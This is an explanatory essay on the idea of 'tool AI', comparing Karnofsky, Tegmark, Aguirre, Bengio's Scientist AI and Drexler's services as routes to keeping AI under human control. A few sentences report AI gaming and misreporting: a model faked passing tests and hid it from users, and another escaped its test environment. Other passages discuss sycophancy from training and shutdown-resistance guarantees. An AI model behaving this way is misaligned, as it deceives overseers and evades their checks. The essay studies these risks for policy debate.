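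On LessWrong, a reader asked Tegmark about the arguments that tool AI only looks safer than other AI. He replied that he had defined tool AI as controllable, so an AI without a quantitative guarantee would fail the standard, and the burden of proof would fall on the company. In response, a reader objected that most people hear "tool" and think of something like a hammer, which does nothing on its own, whereas Tegmark's definition would include agents that operate independently as long as someone could control them. The reader thought it looked like a new name for what the field already called safe, aligned or controllable AI. Another reader pointed out that a perfectly controllable assistant could still help its user build something uncontrollable. Tegmark answered that sensible standards would also ban fully unrestricted assistants and allow more limited ones.

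The objection to the definition is correct. If "tool" means "controllable", tools are controllable by definition, which does not help an engineer build one. Tegmark added a rule about who has to prove that a system is controllable and what happens if they cannot. The point about assistants returns to Karnofsky's own 2011 worry about malicious users.

The Future of Life Institute campaigned on the idea at once. On 12 November 2024, Tegmark told the Web Summit in Lisbon that people could have an inspiring future with tool AI if they did not build AGI, which he called "unnecessary, undesirable and preventable", as Nextgov's *'Team Human' vs. AI* (2024) reported. The institute's newsletter repeated his call for governments and industry to develop tool AI instead of AGI.

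### Aguirre's gates

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the institute, gave the term a more exact meaning in *Keep The Future Human* (2025). He treats autonomy, generality and capability as three overlapping circles. AGI and superintelligence lie where all three overlap, and Tool AI is everything outside that region. Aguirre asks people to reject the idea that AGI is inevitable, and he wants governments to close the "gates" to the region where the circles overlap.

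He grades the remaining systems by how many of the properties they combine. In *Engineering the future*, the essay's ninth chapter, he considers systems strong in only one property the least problematic, such as an auction-bidding bot that is autonomous but neither general nor very capable. Systems that combine two of the properties are more useful and riskier, and need "major efforts to manage". He would also allow composite systems, in which several AI components and ordinary programs work together under human supervision. Such a system might be highly general and capable even though no component came close to AGI.

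Staying outside the overlap is not enough by itself, because he also wants tools to be under "meaningful human control". This has two conditions:

1. People must be deeply involved in what the system does and must not delegate key decisions to it.
2. To the extent that the system does act by itself, there must be a guarantee that limits what it can do. A guarantee is a number giving the probability of some event, together with a reason to believe the number.

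Karnofsky's tool would easily meet the first condition if its users read the plans. The second condition allows some autonomy that Karnofsky's definition excludes. For example, a company that wants to sell a system that runs a warehouse overnight might have to show that the chance of it ignoring a shutdown command is below one in a million per year, and support the figure with a mathematical proof about the program. Aguirre hopes for proofs of this kind, and says that people can already produce them for quite short programs and simple properties. He expects AI to help extend them to the software around a model, and perhaps to the model itself. The programme is, as he says, "very ambitious", since nobody can yet prove much about what a large neural network will do.

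Aguirre claims only that a tool "isn't inherently unsafe", and he compares a chainsaw with a pet tiger. A chainsaw can cut off a leg, but the danger comes from how someone handles it, and a guard and some training reduce it a good deal. A tiger has aims of its own and may attack even an owner who does everything right. The comparison helps explain why Aguirre emphasizes autonomy, though his definition would also include some fairly autonomous systems if they were narrow or not very capable.

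Aguirre thinks people would give up surprisingly little by stopping there. They have only begun to use existing systems, and many of the most capable ones, such as those for scientific prediction, are already narrow. "To do better nuclear physics, we don't need AI to be a nuclear physicist", he writes, because there are human physicists who could use better tools. He admits that cures for diseases would take longer. But he argues that if AGI has some great benefit that tools can't provide, people can still have it later, once someone has made it safe, whereas a mistake made in a hurry might be permanent. This argument is strong for people who expect to be alive later, but accepting it would mean a much greater sacrifice for someone whose illness a faster programme might have cured. Its force also depends on how likely the catastrophe is.

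He lists many remaining dangers. Tools could give criminals the equivalent of a loyal team of chemists, impersonate people on a large scale, displace many workers and manipulate their users. Asked whether society can manage all this, he answers "a clear...maybe", then says it probably can as long as tools stay comparable in power to the most advanced systems of the day. He wrote that in March 2025, and the leading models have improved a great deal since then, so his cautious optimism doesn't necessarily apply to them.

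### A goal for the law

Karnofsky had predicted that AGI would by default be tool AI. Tegmark and Aguirre instead think that companies are racing to build autonomous general systems and will succeed unless somebody stops them, so they want laws to bring about tool AI. Evidence that the industry is building agents counts heavily against Karnofsky's forecast, but Tegmark and Aguirre can cite it as the reason for such laws.

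Aguirre developed the programme in *A Better Path for AI*, an essay series of May 2026. *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements* is a Future of Life Institute podcast interview about the series. Its show notes describe races for attention, attachment, automation and superintelligence, and propose "purpose-built AI tools" instead, with legal liability and limits on access. The contrast is now between tools and replacements for people, which is broader than the earlier contrast between tools and AGI. For example, a companion chatbot designed to make lonely users depend on it could fall well outside the triple overlap, but it is part of the race for attachment that Aguirre wants to end.

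The blogger Donline (2026), who signed the declaration that the series builds on, reposted the launch text, which lists four proposals. The first is an "autonomy-responsibility framework" that would give companies a market incentive to make controllable tools instead of autonomous agents. The second is a tiered system of oversight that becomes stricter as capability and risk increase. The third would govern computing power to prevent the development of superintelligence while allowing other AI development. The fourth is a vision of tool AI as "capable, economically competitive, and under genuine human control".

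### Whether tools would stay tools

The words "economically competitive" are open to the objection Gwern made in 2016, that whoever removes the human reviewer will outcompete whoever keeps one. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI point out that AI companies are trying to build agents because users want them and investors are excited about them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in January 2025 that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year, and Google and Microsoft were promoting agents too.

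Their other argument would hold even if companies wanted to make tools. Developers train an AI rather than write its behaviour line by line, so they get whatever the training rewards. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected values without solving the problem, and users said that it sometimes hid this from them. Anthropic had not asked for cheating, but training had rewarded models that got away with it. OpenAI's o1 escaped its test environment to fix a broken test. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that as training makes AIs more effective, they "tend to get more driven" and behave more like agents. Harder and longer tasks require more initiative, so they expect AIs to show more of it as METR's time horizons rise.

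These cases show that developers may not get a docile tool even when they intend to build one. They are weaker evidence that every capable AI becomes an agent, because people had given these systems tasks and some means of acting. A model that only answers questions might also give a misleading answer, but it would have no test environment to break out of. The argument is most troubling for the middle of Aguirre's scheme, which allows a company to make a general system more capable as long as it does not also become very autonomous. If training for capability also makes the system take more initiative, it may move towards what the scheme forbids while its makers believe they are only improving a tool.

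Aguirre's second condition is meant to address this, since a company that could not prove the limits of its system's behaviour would not be allowed to let it act. Applied strictly, the condition would rule out most of the agents now on sale, and Yudkowsky and Soares would hardly object. *The Problem*, a MIRI statement by Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues including Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), also holds that superintelligent AI would very likely be goal-oriented and calls for an aggressive policy response. Yudkowsky and Soares agree with Aguirre that governments have to intervene, but disagree with him about how far an AI can be improved before it stops being a tool.

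Aguirre answers the objection from incentives by arguing that governments can change them. A company that keeps people in charge would lose to one that doesn't, unless the law forbids the second company's product or makes it ruinously expensive to insure. The executive summary of Keep The Future Human cites nuclear technology, space weapons and the bioengineering of humans as areas where people have set limits and refrained from some activities altogether. These precedents are encouraging, but few businesses were already selling such technologies to millions of customers when the limits were introduced.

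Limits on autonomy would also be harder to enforce than limits on size. Training a very large model takes a lot of specialised hardware, which governments can count and monitor. Turning a finished model into an agent takes only a loop of a few lines of code, and a cap on training would not stop anyone from adding that loop to a model the cap allows. The liability rules in *A Better Path* would have to deter this, but courts can only apply them to developers and users they can identify.

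## How tool AI differs from oracle AI, non-agentic AI, AI services and narrow AI

A law that favours tools over agents must define a tool, but people often confuse tool AI with four other kinds of AI. The terms describe different features. An oracle AI only answers questions, a non-agentic AI has no goals, and a narrow AI has a limited range of abilities. "AI services" refers to many systems that people combine to get general ability. "Tool AI", at least for Karnofsky and Aguirre, is mostly about who keeps control. Several of these terms can apply to one system. A pocket calculator is an oracle because it only answers questions, non-agentic because it has no goals, and narrow because it only does arithmetic.

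In *Superintelligence 15*, Katja Grace separated some of these features by rating AIs on two scales, goal-directedness and oversight. A goal-directed system acts on a set of preferences, whereas other systems react to inputs or follow rules regardless of the result. Oversight is how much ongoing say people have in what the system does. People usually picture a tool as having little goal-directedness and a lot of oversight. Grace thought the two were broadly substitutes, because the more a person directs a machine, the less it has to direct itself.

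She also imagined an exception, an "autonomous tool" that keeps reading scientific papers and writing good science books without trying to bring about any particular result. Bostrom could call this a tool, since nobody designed it to pursue a goal. If it also published the books without asking anyone, Karnofsky would have to say it was in agent mode.

The reverse case is a genie with a preview, which pursues a goal but first describes what it is going to do. Its user gets much the same chance to object as the user of Karnofsky's tool. Grace doubted that this would always help, because the genie has to know that a detail might bother the user in order to mention it. If it misunderstands the user's values and doesn't know how, the preview will probably leave out the details the user would object to.

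Grace's scales say nothing about how general or how capable a system is, and Aguirre's definition depends on both.

### Oracle AI

*Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, seemed to Grace to be the main paper on oracles. It defines an oracle as an AI that can act on the world only by answering questions. The definition doesn't specify why the AI gives the answers it does. Bostrom later wrote that an oracle could be a tool without goals, or a rational agent that people have confined to answering questions.

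Karnofsky accepted the word "oracle" at first. In the telephone call of May 2011, he described a computer that reports the results of possible actions and said that some people called this "Oracle AI". On 25 May Tallinn asked whether the "Google Maps AGI" would need to contain a full-blown oracle. Karnofsky replied the next day that he had been thinking of it as "a form of Oracle".

A year later he distinguished his tool, which had no wants, from an oracle. By then he knew of two conceptions of an oracle. One was an unfriendly AI that people keep in a box and force to answer. The other was an AI carefully designed to want to answer helpfully, and he thought building one was probably as hard as making an AI Friendly.

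The emails between Karnofsky and Tallinn may help explain the change, because Tallinn kept describing the oracle as something with preferences. He suggested that anyone who thought they had designed a safe oracle should consider what it would do if asked a really hard question, such as whether P equals NP, a famous open problem in computer science. Tallinn wrote that the oracle "obviously prefers" a future in which it has the answer, and asked what would stop it from doing damage on the way. Karnofsky said the test sounded reasonable for someone who was worried that their oracle was unsafe. Tallinn also suggested that an oracle might have an implicit goal, such as maximising the probability that its answer is true. Karnofsky had heard this many times from the Institute's supporters, and it had never made sense to him except for programs that rewrite their own code or collect their own data.

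Some readers of the 2012 essay thought he had misread the word "oracle". One insisted that an oracle had always meant an AI with the goal of answering questions, and that the box was a separate idea. Another replied that this hardly mattered because Karnofsky was describing something different from both, perhaps a program that takes a list of options with their scores and returns the option with the highest score.

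Karnofsky's tool is an oracle by the definition in *Thinking Inside the Box*, apart from the few safe actions he allowed it. He still had a good reason to avoid the word "oracle". It doesn't specify whether a system chooses its answers for their effect on the listener, which matters more for safety than whether the system is an oracle. Aguirre has less need to distinguish tools from oracles. He counts "smart and general passive 'oracles'" as tool AI because they lack autonomy.

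### Non-agentic AI

Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, wants to build an AI that has no goals in the first place. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, called it the Scientist AI. They divided agency into three "pillars":

- Affordances are the actions open to a system. A scale can only display a weight, whereas a chess robot can move pieces, to take two examples from Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*.
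- Goal-directedness is a preference for one outcome over another, all else being equal.
- Intelligence is the ability to acquire and use knowledge.

Bengio and colleagues argue that a system needs intelligence, goals and affordances to be dangerous in the way they fear, so removing any one of these would prevent most kinds of loss of control. The Scientist AI would be very intelligent but have no goals and few affordances.

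On this account a chess program has a goal because it ranks winning above losing, even if it only displays its moves and Karnofsky would therefore call it a tool. A language model that has only learned to model human text has no goal, but developers usually give it one through further training, and a user can give it one in the prompt.

The Scientist AI would have two parts. A world model proposes theories that could explain the data and gives each a probability. An inference machine then uses the theories to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. Suppose someone asks whether a new drug will lower blood pressure, and the world model proposes two theories of how the drug works, with probabilities of 70% and 30%. If the drug has a 90% chance of working under the first theory and a 20% chance under the second, the answer is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 69%. Because this sum has only one correct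 result, a perfect inference machine could not choose an answer based on the effect it would have on the world. A real one would be a neural network that approximates the result, so it could still make errors.

Bengio and colleagues compare their design to an oracle. It is also close to the prediction function in Karnofsky's 2011 sketch, the part Tallinn distrusted, without the surrounding code that ranks actions. Karnofsky assumed that people would find a safe way to build that function, and Bengio's group is trying to find one.

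Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that philanthropists put up $40 million for LawZero, the Montreal organisation that Bengio started in June 2025 to build such a system. Much of LawZero's work aims to keep the system from acquiring goals during training. A model that imitates text people wrote for their own purposes may pick up those purposes too, so LawZero attributes claims in the training data to their sources. For example, the claim that the Sun revolves around the Earth is false, but it is true that Ptolemy made it. Training must also ignore what happens in the world after someone uses a prediction. This requirement, which Fornasiere and colleagues call "consequence invariance", rules out ordinary reinforcement learning.

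The latest result is a theorem in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) that puts an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. In simplified form, all possible predictors are sorted into bands by their training loss, which measures how far their answers are from the ideal ones. If *R* is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and *C* is the most that training can multiply that fraction, then the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most *C* × *R*. For example, if *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

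Those two numbers are invented, and the theorem does not include real ones. Bengio and colleagues expect *R* to be tiny because a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. They expect *C* to be small because nothing in the training rewards harmful results. Both expectations are plausible, but they depend on how a real system turns out. So far, the step that attributes claims to sources exists only as a list of requirements. LawZero describes the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions. The argument does not cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes or agents that people build on top of the predictor. In November 2026 Be Giant described the system as still being built.

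Bengio and colleagues want to train the AI inside the box, so that it is very unlikely to develop preferences at all, whereas they say earlier researchers tried to contain a finished superintelligence. Their proposed AI is much closer to Karnofsky's tool than to the captive agent he had objected to.

An AI without goals does not necessarily leave decisions to people. One planned use of the Scientist AI is as a guardrail that blocks another AI's action if the predicted chance of harm is too high. This guardrail would be non-agentic, but it would not fit Karnofsky's tool mode, which requires a person to review each decision. A user could also turn the Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to reach some goal, carrying out the answer and telling it what happened. Tallinn's outer program of 2011 worked in much the same way.

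### Narrow AI

Karnofsky was writing about AGI, although most of his examples were narrow programs. The old LessWrong wiki entry also says that "tool AI" generally refers to AGI. Narrow AI, moreover, can act without anyone's approval. Bengio and colleagues discuss "narrow agentic AIs" that drive cars or operate drug-discovery robots, and think that people might run them safely if their abilities are limited enough.

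On 26 May 2011, Tallinn tried to show Karnofsky that the "Google Maps AGI" had to be either a narrow AI or an oracle. If it was narrow, it was safe only because it was far below human level at something crucial, such as programming or predicting people. If it was an oracle, it seemed safe only because they were imagining it at work in a narrow domain. Tallinn guessed that it was narrow, because Karnofsky had said that it might be able to design all-powerful weapons and cure every disease, yet be unable to improve its own method of prediction. Tallinn took this to mean that it could not program.

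Karnofsky replied on 15 June that the system was not "necessarily narrow". He repeated his doubt that it could improve much on the human method of prediction. He added that predicting a person very precisely might also be impossible, just as people cannot predict an insect very precisely despite being much smarter. Even if he was wrong on both points, he argued, the owner could still choose not to let the system rewrite itself.

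On 21 June Tallinn wrote that he stood corrected about the definition. From then on he treated the system as a full AGI, better than the best human teams at every intellectual task, including programming itself. This definition meant that the system was not narrow, but it made Tallinn's other worry more serious. He argued that such a capable system would certainly think of reprogramming itself, and that it could instead write another AGI. Karnofsky answered that it could suggest these things but not carry them out.

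Karnofsky also gave an example of the narrow AI he expected to overtake the Institute's work, a "philosopher AI" that would be superhuman at philosophy and unable to do anything else.

Tallinn's dilemma is still a good reply to Karnofsky's argument from existing software. Google Maps only displays its routes, and it cannot do much besides plan them. Either fact could explain its good safety record, so that record is weak evidence that a general system would be safe just because it only displays its plans.

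### AI services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler argued that a single system does not have to have general ability on its own. He pictured advanced AI as a large collection of services. A service is a task that a system performs for a person or another program.

One of Drexler's main examples is a translation system, which takes in text, returns a translation and then stops. It might translate better if it knew a lot about psychology or chemistry, but making it translate well and efficiently would focus all that knowledge on the text it was given. Drexler concluded that even superintelligent knowledge of the world need not lead to strategic behaviour.

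Generality comes from one further service that develops new ones. Suppose a hospital wants software that reads a new kind of scan. One system interprets the request and asks for clarification, another suggests designs, others train and test the program, and another monitors it in use. The finished program can only read scans, but together the systems that built it could in time provide almost any service people asked for. Drexler therefore thought a self-modifying AGI agent would add risk but little value.

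Unlike Karnofsky's tools, Drexler's services may act. He lists driving as a service and treats agents as one class of product that can provide services, preferably with bounded tasks. He also accepts that competition will push people to give AI tactical control in markets and on battlefields, where reaction time matters. He thinks strategic decisions are different because speed matters less, the stakes are higher and people can evaluate the advice. This is a reasonable partial answer to Gwern's argument that competition will eliminate the human reviewer. However, it applies only to top-level decisions, and a company could hand AI thousands of smaller ones that add up to a strategy.

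Aguirre's composite systems resemble Drexler's services, except that Aguirre wants people to supervise the whole system. The AI of 2026 only partly matches what Drexler expected. Companies sell AI as a service, but one general model often translates, writes software and plans trips, whereas he expected many specialised systems.

### Five systems under three definitions

The table classifies five systems under the definitions of Karnofsky, Gwern and Aguirre. "Own" marks a classification the author made himself, and "inferred" marks one that seems to follow from his definition. The plain chatbot is a language model that can only reply in text. The coding agent writes software, runs it and fixes the errors without asking at each step.

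| System | Karnofsky's sense | Gwern's sense | Aguirre's sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Maps | Tool (own) | Possibly a "secret agent" (own) | Tool (inferred) |
| AlphaGo | Tool if it displays its moves, agent if it plays them (inferred) | Agent (inferred) | Tool (own) |
| Auction-bidding bot | Agent (inferred) | Agent (inferred) | Tool (own) |
| Plain chatbot | Tool (inferred) | Unclear (inferred) | Tool (own for a small language model, inferred for a larger one) |
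| Coding agent | Agent (inferred) | Agent (inferred) | Depends on its generality, capability and limits (inferred) |

Karnofsky, Gwern and Aguirre differ most clearly over the bidding bot. It spends its owner's money without asking, so Karnofsky and Gwern would have to call it an agent. Aguirre's Keep The Future Human lists it among the least problematic systems, along with AlphaGo, which is narrow and easy to control even though it chooses moves in order to win. Aguirre accepts a system that chooses actions, as long as it lacks the other properties that would make it AGI. His rules would still require some guaranteed limit on the bot, such as a spending cap.

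Gwern was not the only one to doubt that even Google Maps is clearly a tool. A member of Grace's reading group tentatively classed GPS driving assistants as genies, along with industrial robots.

The chatbot is hard to classify under Gwern's definition because a model that only predicts text counts as a tool, but later training may change what it does. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* argues that training an assistant to please people makes it "care" about the effects of its answers, which leads to flattery and unintended goals. Bengio's test distinguishes such an assistant from a pure text predictor because only the assistant has a goal, but Karnofsky's test does not, since a person reads the output of both.

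Whether Aguirre would call the coding agent a tool depends on the product. A weak agent that only repairs one company's website might count as one. The strongest agents already combine autonomy with a good deal of generality and capability, and he would want much stricter controls on them.

### "AI tools" and "tool use"

In everyday speech, an "AI tool" is any AI product that helps someone do something, including a coding agent. Aguirre defines "Tool AI" but also uses the phrase "AI tools", for example when he writes that these could speed up progress in other technologies. A reader who takes "AI tools" in the everyday sense may think he approves of far more products than he does.

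"Tool use" means that a model operates other software. A language model with internet access may send emails, query databases and run code. These abilities are affordances in Bengio's sense, and each gives the model another way to act without a person. A company can therefore accurately advertise a product as an "AI tool" with excellent "tool use" even if it runs entirely in what Karnofsky called agent mode.
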